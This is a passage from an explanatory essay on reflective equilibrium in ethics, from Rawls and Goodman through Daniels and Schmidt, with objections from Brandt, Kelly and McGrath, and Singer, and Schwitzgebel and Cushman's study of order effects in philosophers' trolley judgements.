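# Reflective equilibrium: revising moral principles and judgements against each other

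## What reflective equilibrium is and where it came from

Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also judges that it would be right to lie to a killer about where his intended victim is hiding. She cannot keep both views, so she has to change one of them.

Reflective equilibrium is both a method for resolving conflicts of this kind and the state a person reaches by resolving them. The conflict here is between a principle, a general moral claim meant to account for many judgements, and a judgement, a moral view the person actually holds, in this case about a single situation. She might restrict the principle so that it forbids lying except to protect a life, or she might decide that the principle was right and the lie would be wrong. Either change has consequences for her other beliefs, so she will probably have to adjust something again. If she adds the exception, for example,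 she has to consider whether it covers perjury to save a guilty man from execution. She is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree after these adjustments.

The method and the state are easy to confuse because they share a name, but a person can follow the method for years without reaching the state. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, also uses the phrase for the theory that people's beliefs in some area are justified when they are in this state. One can use the method and still doubt the theory. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) define the state so that a person's beliefs must fit together and, because the equilibrium is "reflective", she must know that they do.

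Carl Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has called it the only defensible one. Knight adds that far more philosophers use it than endorse it. Anyone who proposes a principle, tries it on examples and then amends it is probably using something like this method, which is dominant partly because it is described so loosely.

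### Rawls's procedure of 1951

John Rawls, the American political philosopher who later named the method, published an early version of it in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, this was his first article and came out of his 1950 doctoral dissertation. Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests, at least in some cases. He thought the objectivity of ethics depended on the answer, rather than on whether values exist as a special kind of object. His model was inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Philosophers in that field look for rules behind the judgements about evidence that people already make in science and daily life.

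The procedure runs in a fixed order, and Rawls began by defining a competent judge as a person of at least normal intelligence who knows the ordinary facts of the world and the facts of the case, who will reconsider an opinion when given reasons, and who can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He deliberately left out which principles such a person accepts, because he planned to support principles by showing that competent judges already decide in accordance with them. That support would be worthless if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

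He then picked out these judges' considered judgements, the ones they make under conditions that favour getting things right, such as knowing the facts and having nothing personal at stake. Next he looked for what he called an explication of those judgements, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who deliberately applied them to the same cases to the same verdict on each case as the judges had reached without them. An explication is not an account of what moral words mean, or of what causes people to judge as they do. Only a considered judgement that it contradicts or fails to cover counts against it. Rawls also wanted it to be simple, since a separate principle for every case would achieve nothing.

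Up to this point, the procedure moves from judgements to principles. Rawls's last step was to ask whether the principles are justifiable, and he gave four tests for this. A principle should fit the considered judgements and be able to win over competent judges after open criticism. It should also settle questions that still trouble them, such as punishment, much as a scientific theory gains support by predicting facts that were unknown when it was built. The fourth test moves from principles back to judgements. Sometimes a principle conflicts with certain considered judgements, and the judges, comparing the two, come to feel that the judgements are mistaken. Rawls pointed out that people often blame others for characteristics they could not have chosen to change. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such characteristics, many will withdraw the blame and keep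 the rule.

Principles could therefore already overturn some judgements in 1951. Rawls had in mind only a "subclass" of the judgements, and he wanted to try this on principles that had passed the other three tests. He hoped, but did not require, that someone could then explain why those judgements were mistaken, for instance by a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. None of the four tests reopens the question of who is a competent judge. The procedure reads as a series of stages with a correction at the end.

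Rawls tried the procedure on his own seven principles of justice. He applied one to the Inquisition's persecution of heretics, which the Inquisition had defended on the ground that their teaching caused other people to be damned. The principle allows one person's claim to be denied for the sake of another's only if there is evidence that satisfying the first would interfere with the second. There was no evidence that heretical teaching damned anyone, so by this principle the persecution was unjust. This verdict agrees with a judgement nearly everyone had already made, as the explication requires, but the example does not use the test in which a judgement has to be revised.

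### Goodman's circle

In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), a lecture printed in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman, writing about logic, asked what justifies an inference. People usually justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, but the rules need justifying too. Goodman thought that a rule of deduction is valid if it accords with the particular deductions that people make and accept. Some earlier philosophers had instead appealed to self-evident axioms, and others to the nature of the human mind.

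Goodman admitted that justifying inferences by rules and rules by inferences looks flagrantly circular, but he called the circle virtuous. A rule that would let us pass from "all dogs are mammals" to "all mammals are dogs" has to be rejected because nobody will accept the conclusion. But if a gambler sees five reds in a row and infers that black is due, he has to reject the inference, because it breaks a rule of probability that he is unwilling to amend on reflection. Goodman held that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either".

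He compared this to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to fit the things people call trees, and once people adopt it, they can use it to decide unclear cases. Sometimes they let a definition override common usage because it is convenient or theoretically useful, as when they accept a definition of "fish" that leaves out whales.

Unlike Rawls's procedure, Goodman's has no panel of competent judges and no order of steps, since neither the rules nor the inferences come first. This makes it simpler but also more open to objection. Goodman said that drawing a sharp line between justifying inductive inferences and describing ordinary inductive practice distorts the problem. If a whole community reasoned badly but consistently, he would have no obvious grounds for criticizing its rules.

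Philosophers often trace reflective equilibrium to Goodman, because Rawls cited him when introducing the name. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, doubts this. Rawls was working out his version around 1950, at about the same time as Goodman, W. V. O. Quine and Morton White were developing theirs, and he later named Aristotle and the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick as earlier practitioners. Schmidt concludes that several people probably arrived at the basic idea independently. The dates and the reversing test in Rawls's article support this conclusion. But the fully symmetrical form, in which either principles or judgements may be revised at any point, appears in Goodman's lecture and not in Rawls's article.

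### The name, and the end of exemptions

Rawls adopted the symmetrical form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). He defends principles of justice through an imagined choice, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Different descriptions of this situation may yield different principles, so Rawls proposed to check the description against the convictions that people already have.

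Some moral convictions are very firm, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust. Rawls called these provisional fixed points, which any acceptable principle should match. People are much less sure about the just distribution of wealth, and there they should be readier to follow the principles. If a principle and a conviction disagree, we can change either the conviction or the description of the original position, the imagined choice from which the principles follow. Rawls expected that going back and forth in this way would eventually bring principles and convictions into line. Kauppinen and Hirvelä observe that this differs a little from Goodman's approach, because Rawls adjusted the imagined choice instead of weighing principles against judgements directly. Rawls called the result an equilibrium because principles and judgements coincide, and reflective because we know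 which principles our judgements conform to and where those principles come from.

Rawls also allowed for revision when our principles and judgements don't conflict. He called moral philosophy Socratic, meaning that we may want to change our judgements once we see the principles behind them. For example, a man might discover that all his views about who deserves help follow the rule that people like himself come first. Seeing how exactly the rule fits his views may make him want to change them.

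The panel of judges had gone by this time. For his purposes, Rawls wrote, only the views of the reader and the author count.

*The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974, printed 1975) contains Rawls's plainest statement on revision. He wrote that people have considered judgements at every level, from views on particular situations and institutions up to first principles and the formal conditions that any moral view has to meet, and that none of these is "in principle immune to revision". A general claim that a person firmly believes therefore counts as a considered judgement, just as a judgement about a particular case can. In his 1951 account, a tested principle could displace some judgements at the last step, but by 1974 any element could give way to any other at any time. Critics have therefore asked whether such a process ever establishes anything before it ends.

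In the same paper, Rawls gave the method a modest aim. He proposed to set aside the question of moral truth and investigate the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. He called this "a kind of psychology". Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that most later writers ignored this description and treated reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying moral beliefs. The objection that a person's beliefs might all fit together and still be false is a serious one against a method of justification, but it has little force against an attempt to find out what she is committed to.

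### Narrow and wide

In 1971 Rawls distinguished two ways of bringing principles and judgements into agreement. A person might consider only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and smooth out small discrepancies. Or she might consider every principle she could plausibly come to accept, together with the philosophical arguments for each. In 1974 he called the results narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. He was interested in the wide kind.

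The woman with the rule against lying reaches a narrow equilibrium when she adds her exception for saving lives and finds that the rule now matches her other judgements. To reach a wide one, she would also have to ask whether deceit is wrong in itself or only because of the harm it tends to do, study how utilitarians and Kantians have answered that question, and consider how far social life depends on people trusting each other's word. She might then keep the amended rule with better reasons for it, or she might become a utilitarian.

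Norman Daniels gave the wide version its standard form in a 1979 article on theory acceptance in ethics. He described a person who seeks coherence among three sets of beliefs: her considered judgements, a set of moral principles, and a set of background theories about such things as persons, society or the role of morality. Arguments for and against a principle are drawn from these theories. Rawls assumed, for example, that persons are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons matter much less than we suppose, and anyone who agrees with him has a reason to view utilitarian principles more favourably, since they permit that kind of compensation. Daniels required the background theories to have some support beyond the judgements that support the principles.

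Matters of fact can have a similar effect. In *Reflective equilibrium*, their introduction to a collection of papers in the journal *Synthese*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise Manuel Cordes's example of the rule against double jeopardy, which stops courts from trying a person again for the same offence. Once DNA testing could produce strong new evidence after an acquittal, the rule clashed with many people's judgements about particular cases, and British lawmakers gave up its strict form. This happened because people's beliefs about evidence had changed, and it didn't require anyone to change their view of justice first.

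Daniels may not have described what Rawls had in mind. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* gives several reasons for doubt, the best of which is the title of Rawls's own paper, "The Independence of Moral Theory". Rawls argued there that moral theory is largely independent of the theory of meaning, epistemology and the problem of personal identity, and Daniels brought in theories of this sort. Daniels's version still became the standard one.

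The wide method is hard to limit. If it includes theories relevant to ethics, it must also include the theories relevant to those, and it soon takes in the whole of philosophy. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the task, and settled for studying the conceptions known from the tradition along with any others that came to mind. Scanlon had a different worry, that the method amounts to the truism that we should consider all the arguments and judge them on their merits. He thought this charge largely correct but not fatal, because someone who follows the method still cannot single out one class of judgements beforehand as justified on some other basis, or leave out any class of considered judgements.

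### Foundations or coherence

Scanlon's reply touches on an old problem about justification in general. If one belief gets its support from another, and that one from a third, the chain seems to need an end. Foundationalists say it ends in beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists say that beliefs support each other rather than in a line, and that a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that fit together.

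Most philosophers count reflective equilibrium as coherentist, and Rawls's own words support this reading. He denied that a conception of justice can be deduced from self-evident premises, and said that its justification consists in "everything fitting together into one coherent view". Kauppinen and Hirvelä divide coherentism into a negative and a positive claim. The negative claim is that no moral belief is fully justified unless it coheres with the person's other beliefs, moral and non-moral. Intuitionists such as W. D. Ross reject this because they take some moral truths to be self-evident. The positive claim is that the right sort of coherence is enough for justification. Someone who accepts the negative claim but rejects the positive one comes close to scepticism, unless intuition and coherence can together justify moral beliefs when neither can alone.

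Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also sets out the case for a foundationalist reading. A principle, however elegant, has no effect on the equilibrium until the person judges that it has some merit. All justification in the process therefore depends on judgements that she simply has. These are modest foundations, since she may revise any of them. Schmidt, using terms from the epistemologist Laurence BonJour, holds that the method is incompatible only with strong foundationalism, the kind Descartes sought to build on certainties.

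Despite their labels, the two camps agree that a person begins with the judgements she has and may give up any of them. They disagree about whether a judgement has some claim to belief before she has brought it into agreement with anything else. If judgements have no such claim, it is hard to see how making them cohere could create one, but if they do, their justification does not come from coherence alone. Brun and colleagues describe a further option from the same collection, in which Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun propose separating the method from coherentism altogether.

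### Schmidt's minimal definition

With so much in dispute, the philosopher Kenneth Walden concluded that there is no positive description of reflective equilibrium to give. For him it is only a refusal to settle in advance what the evidence, the procedures or the goals of an inquiry must be. Schmidt, whose paper belongs to the *Synthese* collection, replies that this excludes too little. It does not even rule out a person who infers her views from a supposedly certain truth that she has never questioned. He offers four conditions instead, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient for following the method:

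1. A person starts from what she actually believes, and may add any theory or hypothesis that she thinks worth considering.
2. She treats every belief that enters the process or results from it as open to revision.
3. She takes into account everything that she would find relevant on due reflection, as far as time and effort allow, and she compares whole systems of belief instead of settling each conflict in isolation.
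4. She adopts the system that is most plausible as a whole, given how its parts bear on each other and how strongly she believes them.

Schmidt calls the condition on starting points "minimalistic foundationalism". Despite the name, it specifies only where the starting points come from and leaves open whether they deserve any trust. His earlier book, *Reflective Equilibrium as a Form of Life* (2022), used "weak foundationalism" instead. The condition on revision covers even beliefs that the person takes to be necessary truths, because she may be wrong about which truths are necessary.

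Schmidt's condition on choosing a system uses plausibility where the usual account uses coherence. He sees no reason to accept a system that one finds less plausible merely because it is more coherent, and he notes that every formal measure of coherence so far has had problems. However, he does not define plausibility, and each person judges it for themselves, so two people could meet all four conditions and end up with incompatible moralities.

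The definition leaves out Rawls's restriction to considered judgements and Daniels's demand for independent support. Schmidt treats these as optional additions that their supporters must defend using the basic method. That seems right, since philosophers who reject one or the other still use recognisably the same method. His conditions cover the accounts of Rawls, Daniels and two later defenders of the method, Michael DePaul and Catherine Elgin, but exclude strong foundationalists such as Wolfgang Kuhlmann.

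Schmidt's conditions fit less well with the familiar picture of going back and forth. Goodman and Rawls described people who amend a principle at one point and drop a judgement at another, but on Schmidt's conditions a person should compare the candidate systems as wholes before changing anything. He answers that the moves back and forth are "merely virtual". A person tries out a change to see what would follow from it, and so learns which of her beliefs conflict and how strongly she holds them. She actually gives up a belief only when she chooses a whole system.

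## Which judgements go in, and how much they count

Schmidt's definition lets a person start from whatever she believes, but in *A Theory of Justice* Rawls allowed only considered judgements. He also replaced the competent judges of his 1951 account with conditions that any reader can try to meet. A person must be able to judge correctly, which includes knowing the relevant facts. She must also have the opportunity to do so, which means not being frightened or upset at the time. Finally, she must want the right answer, which is doubtful if she stands to gain from a particular one.

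Carl Knight turned these conditions into a checklist in his 2017 chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, a guide to using the method in political theory. He rules out judgements made under the influence of tiredness, drink or distress, and he expects a theorist to drop a position she has defended in print if the arguments go against it, however embarrassing that is. Before working through an example of his own, he notes that it is 9.32 in the morning and that he has slept well. He finds personal gain harder to exclude, since almost any principle of social justice would affect the theorist's own income. He advises taking particular care when rejecting a principle that doesn't serve one's interests.

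These conditions concern the circumstances in which a judgement is made, not its content. Knight thinks this is the right way to filter judgements. If a person's beliefs contradict each other, she will find out as she compares them, so she doesn't need to remove the contradiction beforehand. A drunk person can't rely on the process in the same way, because he would be drunk while carrying it out. This is a good reason to be sober when reviewing one's judgements, but a weaker reason to exclude a judgement first made in anger, since the person can review it when she is calm.

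The philosopher David Lewis did without the filter. He regarded intuitions and philosophical theories alike as opinions, some firmer or more general than others, and thought a philosopher should try to bring all of them into equilibrium. She hasn't reached equilibrium if her official theory conflicts with what she can't help thinking when she isn't doing philosophy. Lewis's view is less careless than it sounds because, as Knight points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it concerns only the start of the process, and a person can revise a bad judgement later. The filter matters more when she has little time, because she will then reconsider few of her judgements.

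### Hesitant judgements

Rawls also proposed discarding judgements that a person makes with hesitation or little confidence. Knight calls this the confidence constraint. Scanlon accepts a mild form of it. He sees nothing wrong with trying to account for all of a person's judgements, but thinks the confident ones may be a good place to start.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, objected that the constraint defeats Rawls's purpose. If Rawls wanted to describe a person's moral capacity, he would distort the description by leaving out some of what that capacity produces. A person is more likely to give up a hesitant judgement later, when it conflicts with something else, but this is no reason to dismiss it at the start.

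Knight's 2006 paper *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* supports Raz with an example. Two principles, P and Q, each give verdicts on the same ten cases. A person holds all ten of P's verdicts with little confidence. She is completely sure of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If she first discards her hesitant judgements, Q wins because the only judgement left supports it, even though P matches her views better in nine of the ten cases.

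Knight objects to deciding between P and Q before weighing the judgements for each. He allows that P might lose, since one firm conviction might outweigh ten weak inclinations. Suppose, as a simplification, that the weights of judgements add up, and that the sure judgement has weight 1 and each hesitant one has weight *w*. P then has total support of 10*w* and Q has 1, so P wins if *w* is greater than one tenth, but the confidence constraint sets *w* at zero for everyone.

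The same thing can happen in politics. In his 2017 chapter, Knight imagines being certain that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and less certain that people have rights to privacy, to a public trial and to a limit on detention before trial. If he includes only the certain judgement, the resulting principles will permit almost any breach of civil rights, even though most of his judgements count against this. He also describes a man with far-right commitments who dimly sees some appeal in equality and liberty. The constraint would exclude those weaker judgements, which might have changed his mind.

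These examples make a convincing case against a filter, but they don't show that confidence is irrelevant. Knight agrees that a firm judgement should usually carry more weight. He thinks it will anyway, since people are slower to give up what they firmly believe.

### Judgements without evidence

Some philosophers would let in only judgements that are already justified. Gerald Gaus argued that clearly unjustified beliefs are a liability, and he agreed with Quine and Joseph Ullian that a rational person drops a belief after looking for evidence for it and finding none. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have made a similar proposal. Knight calls this requirement the epistemic constraint.

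His objection starts from his very firm judgement that no fellow citizen should starve when this is avoidable. He can point out that the starving person will suffer and eventually die, but these facts alone are not evidence that anyone *should* prevent it. The judgement simply seems plausible to him before he has any theory. Unless this is enough for it to be included, hardly any basic moral belief can be, but if it is enough, the constraint excludes very little.

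A milder version of the constraint excludes only logical inconsistencies and factual mistakes. Knight accepted this version in 2006, but by 2017 he had rejected it too. People disagree about what counts as an error of reasoning or fact, and he thought they should settle such questions by considering all the relevant theories together, because a decision made beforehand might not fit the most plausible overall position.

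The change probably matters little in ordinary cases. Someone who wants to ban a vaccine because she believes it causes a disease has reason to reconsider once she learns that it doesn't, whether she checks before she starts or halfway through. If she waits until halfway through, though, she may already have amended a principle to fit the mistaken judgement, and she will have to undo that as well.

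### How much the starting point counts

Catherine Elgin thinks that the judgements a person starts with have an advantage over those formed later. She grants a presumption to initially tenable commitments, which are the views a person has some independent motive for holding at the outset. The person may give them up, but only for a reason. Elgin worries that beliefs can support each other well merely because someone has ignored everything that counts against them, as a conspiracy theorist's beliefs often do. Initially tenable commitments tie the system to something outside itself, because the person held them for reasons other than their fit with the rest.

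Michael DePaul gives the starting point no such advantage. He distinguishes a conservative version of the method from a radical one. In the conservative version, a person changes her judgements only to remove conflicts among them, and she settles each conflict according to how strongly she held the judgements at the start. DePaul remarked that once someone had listed her initial judgements and their strengths, perhaps a machine could do the rest. The conservative version assumes that we begin with as much of the truth about morality as we will ever have. In the radical version, which he prefers, a person revises her judgements wherever reflection leads her. She may undergo a moral conversion after reading Marx or Nietzsche and end up with a view that has little in common with her old one.

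DePaul also allows experiences other than argument to change a person's judgements. Knight agrees, and gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Even if the film contains no philosophy, it can correct for his narrow experience. Knight requires people to seek out any available experiences that might offset the biases in their upbringing but, like DePaul, makes an exception for experiences that corrupt. This exception is hard to apply because the experience may already have changed the judgements a person uses to decide whether it taught her something or corrupted her.

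The two positions are closer than they look. Elgin admits that a consideration with no initial standing can sometimes dislodge a commitment that had some, and DePaul's convert presumably has reasons for her conversion. Their disagreement matters most when an old view and a new one are equally coherent and well argued. Elgin's presumption then favours the old view, while DePaul's radical version gives it no advantage for being older. Formal models of the method can measure faithfulness to initial commitments, but someone still has to decide how much it should count.

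Elgin's worry about closed systems also applies to philosophers. After a utilitarian has spent twenty years defending her theory, it may have shaped all her judgements about cases, leaving her nothing independent to test it against. The political theorist Alice Baderin has proposed that philosophers test their theories against the public's judgements about particular cases. A philosopher may reject these judgements, but if she never adapts her theory to any, she probably isn't using the method in earnest. One difficulty is that the public doesn't revise its judgements in response to her principles, so only she makes adjustments.

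A presumption in favour of initial judgements makes sense only if they have some credibility to begin with, and the best-known objection to reflective equilibrium is that they don't.

### Believed but not credible

Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making a set of beliefs more coherent improves their justification only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that believing something does not make it credible. A report of an observation has initial credibility because of how the person came by it. A firm moral conviction has nothing comparable, so Brandt treated it as no better than fiction and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

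Knight replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this objection focuses on the judgements and neglects the process of revising them. In Scanlon's description, a person identifies her considered judgements, learns more about them, and may change them as she considers principles that would account for them. Knight argues that someone who has done this typically has a more credible view than someone whose opinions contradict each other and cover only a few cases. That comparison is fair, but the person relies on further judgements at every step, and Brandt can question the credibility of those too. The process could make her views more consistent without making them any truer.

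In his 2006 paper, Knight answers Brandt more directly. He argues that someone's belief in a moral claim is evidence, though weak, that the claim is true, because we can't rule out moral subjectivism, here the view that believing a moral claim makes it true. Suppose subjectivism has probability *s*, and that if it is false, a claim has the same probability *b* of being true whether or not anyone believes it. A claim that someone believes then has probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*, and one that nobody believes has probability (1 − *s*)*b*. The difference is *s*, so if subjectivism has a one per cent chance of being true, belief adds one percentage point.

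The reasoning is valid, but it gives the same one point to every moral claim that anyone believes, including the claims of fanatics, so it can't favour one conviction over another. Knight adds that moral truths may exist independently of us and be accessible only through philosophical reflection. That would give extra credit to judgements that survive reflection, but Brandt doubted, among other things, that reflection leads towards the truth.

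Knight makes a stronger point when he asks what else could serve as evidence. No observation shows what is right or wrong, and Brandt offers no other evidence that would favour one moral belief over another. If moral judgements have no credibility, that is a problem for any view that rests on them, not just for reflective equilibrium. This doesn't prove that they have any credibility. A defender of the method has to assume that at least some of them do, as do most critics who hold moral views of their own.

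### The random killer

Kelly and McGrath (2010) accept that some judgements are reasonable starting points, but they object that the method also lets in some that plainly are not. They imagine a person who judges that morality requires him to kill someone at random now and then. He may be calm, well informed, disinterested and completely confident in this judgement, so it meets all of Rawls's conditions. If he makes no mistakes afterwards, he could reach a wide reflective equilibrium that still includes it. They conclude that the method is incorrect, because a person can follow it perfectly and end with an unreasonable view. They contrast this with science, where someone who begins with baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies the flies by the best procedures should lose those opinions. If any survived, it would no longer be unreasonable to hold them.

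In the first of his three replies, Knight says he expects the man to lose his judgement during a wide process, once he has compared it with rival principles, arguments and theories about persons. This is likely if the man's other beliefs are fairly ordinary, but much less likely if they are as strange as the judgement itself, and Kelly and McGrath are free to imagine him that way.

Knight also points out that the man held his view from the start, so the method didn't lead him to it. That is true but doesn't help much. If reaching equilibrium is supposed to justify a belief, it matters which beliefs can remain in equilibrium, wherever they came from.

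Knight's last reply is that science has the same weakness. Suppose a student of fruit flies believes that God created them within the last ten thousand years, and that religious duty forbids her to consider evidence against this. Careful study of fruit flies need not change her mind, and her belief will still be unreasonable. But a scientist who refuses to consider evidence is not following the best scientific procedures, so this example doesn't match the killer's case. Knight himself notes earlier in the chapter that a political theorist may reject a confident moral judgement because it conflicts with an attractive principle, whereas a scientist may not discard a confident observation because it conflicts with her favourite hypothesis. Observations of the flies can therefore correct a scientist's beliefs, but only the killer's own other judgements can correct his.

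Scanlon's better answer is that someone may search for reflective equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles he reaches. Other people can examine where he started and what he changed, and conclude that he went wrong. This deals with the random killer, but only by giving up the claim that being in equilibrium is enough for justification.

### Evolved responses

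Few people judge that random killing is required, but Peter Singer's argument is more troubling because it applies to judgements that almost everyone makes. Most people think they owe more to relatives than to strangers. Singer observes that genes which favour helping relatives are more likely to spread among social mammals, so we would probably believe this whether or not it was correct.

Singer makes the same argument about the trolley problem, a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can turn a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept turning the switch but reject the push. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people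 considered "personal" cases such as the push. Singer explains the different responses by our evolutionary history: our ancestors could kill each other at close range for millions of years, while nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until about two centuries ago. He thinks it has no moral importance how long a way of killing has been possible, and he sees little point in building a theory to match responses that arose from this history.

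Folke Tersman, a defender of the method, points out two ways to accommodate Singer. A person could narrow the definition of a considered judgement to exclude emotional responses of this kind. Or she could include them, treat Singer's account of their origin as a background theory, and use it to revise them. Knight prefers to include them. He expects that someone convinced by Singer would give less weight to judgements that favour family members or condemn direct physical harm, and perhaps more to impartial ones.

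Singer had anticipated this reply. He has no objection to a method wide enough to let someone reject all her ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks such a method is no longer distinctive, since even a philosopher who threw out every intuition and built an ethical system on one indubitable truth would count as following it. Knight answers that being allowed to reject all one's ordinary beliefs is different from doing so, and that any replacement beliefs would also be open to revision. Knight is right, and this answer preserves the difference between reflective equilibrium and a system built on certainties. Knight thinks Singer later seemed to concede the point.

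Singer's argument also depends on a judgement of the kind the method uses. Evolutionary theory can explain why the push feels worse, but it can't establish that how long people have been killing in a particular way is morally irrelevant. Singer judges that it doesn't matter, and nearly everyone will agree with him. He is using a confident general judgement to correct one about a particular case, as people routinely do in reflective equilibrium. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust certain judgements, but not to abandon the method.

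### What philosophers do with trolley cases

Singer's account of where these judgements come from is hard to test. It is easier to test whether people's judgements change with things they would themselves call irrelevant, such as the order in which they read two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran such a test on professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist these effects, in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*.

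They recruited participants by email from university departments in the United States. Of those who answered, 497 had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 had graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Each participant read two trolley-type cases in random order and rated the action in each case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One case was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

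Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

The order made a clear difference to the answers. These are the results for all participants together:

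| Measure | One order | The other order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 when read first | 4.2 when read second |
| Average rating of Drop | 4.8 when read first | 4.3 when read second |
| Average rating of Push | 5.5 when read first | 5.2 when read second |
| Gave Push and Switch the same rating | 24% with Switch first | 45% with Switch second |
| Gave Drop and Switch the same rating | 46% with Switch first | 70% with Switch second |

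The shift for Switch was about six tenths of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, and the shift for Push was less than two tenths. People who had just condemned the push tended to rate the switch more harshly to match, but people who had just approved of the switch were much less inclined to rate the push more favourably.

Philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else, and the sample was large enough that even a fairly small difference between the two groups would probably have shown up. Reflection changed people's answers, since those who received the extra instructions were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent against 54), but it did not detectably reduce the effect of order. Being familiar with the trolley problem, claiming expertise on it, or having held a stable opinion about it beforehand did not help either. Among the ethics specialists,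 26 per cent rated the pair the same with Switch first and 56 per cent with Switch second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of the other philosophers. The specialists may have done worse only by chance, and all the comparisons among philosophers are less certain than the main result because they involve smaller numbers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording, using cases modelled on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so each saves 200 on average. When the options described how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described how many would be saved, only 32 per cent did. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent. Philosophers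 who said they were experts on framing effects did no better than the rest.

The psychologist David Mandel suggests that such answers could be rational, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each case was worded the same whether it came first or second, but when it came second, the answers moved towards those people gave under the opposite wording. Experts on these cases would presumably also know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

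Many of these judgements would have counted as considered by Rawls's standards, even though they depended on the order of the pages. Nothing suggests that the participants were generally upset or uninformed, and none of them stood to gain from their answers about a hypothetical boxcar case. The confidence constraint would not have helped much either, if a stable opinion is a fair sign of confidence.

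The evidence that such distortions spread from judgements to principles is weaker. In a 2012 study, the same researchers found that order affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. They did not replicate this in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order and 62 per cent after the other. They did find that 32 per cent of philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push.

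Knight responds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person seeking wide reflective equilibrium can treat such findings as a background theory and compensate for them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment doesn't refute this, because it tested the judgements that go into the method, not the method as a whole. Participants spent a minute or two on each case, and nobody showed them how their answers would have differed in the other order. But the results suggest that knowing about a bias isn't enough to remove it. Once a person has read two cases in one order, she can't read them for the first time in the other, so she can't easily discover the effect of order by examining her own mind. She has to learn about it from how other people answer, and then decide how far to discount her own judgement.

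It may still be unclear which judgement she should discount. Her rating of the switch probably depends on what she read before it, while her rating of the push hardly does, which is a reason to rely on her judgement about the push. Singer's argument is a reason to rely on her judgement about the switch instead. Averaged over both orders, participants rated Push 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Push and Drop differ mainly in whether the killer uses his hands, so about half of the gap between Push and Switch seems to come from physical contact, the feature Singer tells us to ignore.

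## How principles and judgements correct each other

A principle has implications for a case only when combined with facts about that case. Suppose a woman believes that parents may decide which medical treatments their child receives. She hears about a boy who has lost a lot of blood in an accident and whose parents refuse a transfusion on religious grounds. Since a transfusion is a medical treatment, her principle implies that the doctors must respect the refusal. But she also believes that the boy will die without the blood, and she judges that the doctors should give it to him.

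Her principle would match this judgement if the principle and the facts she used to apply it together implied the judgement. Instead, they imply that the judgement is false. She can't consistently accept the principle, the facts and the judgement, but logic doesn't settle which one she should give up.

She could amend the principle so that parents may decide unless their refusal endangers the child's life, or she could keep it and reluctantly conclude that the doctors should not overrule the parents. She could also check her facts. If another treatment the parents accept would work just as well, she no longer has a reason to want the doctors to overrule them, and the conflict disappears without any change to her principle. Or she could reconsider why parents have this authority. If she had assumed that children belong to their parents, she might come to think instead that parents decide because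 they usually know best what is good for the child. On this background theory, their authority ends where they are clearly wrong about the child's good, so the theory supports the amended principle.

Whatever she changes, she then has to repeat the process. She may not like all of the amended principle's implications for other cases, such as parents who refuse a vaccine against a disease that rarely kills, or a fifteen-year-old who refuses a blood transfusion against his parents' wishes.

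### When the facts change

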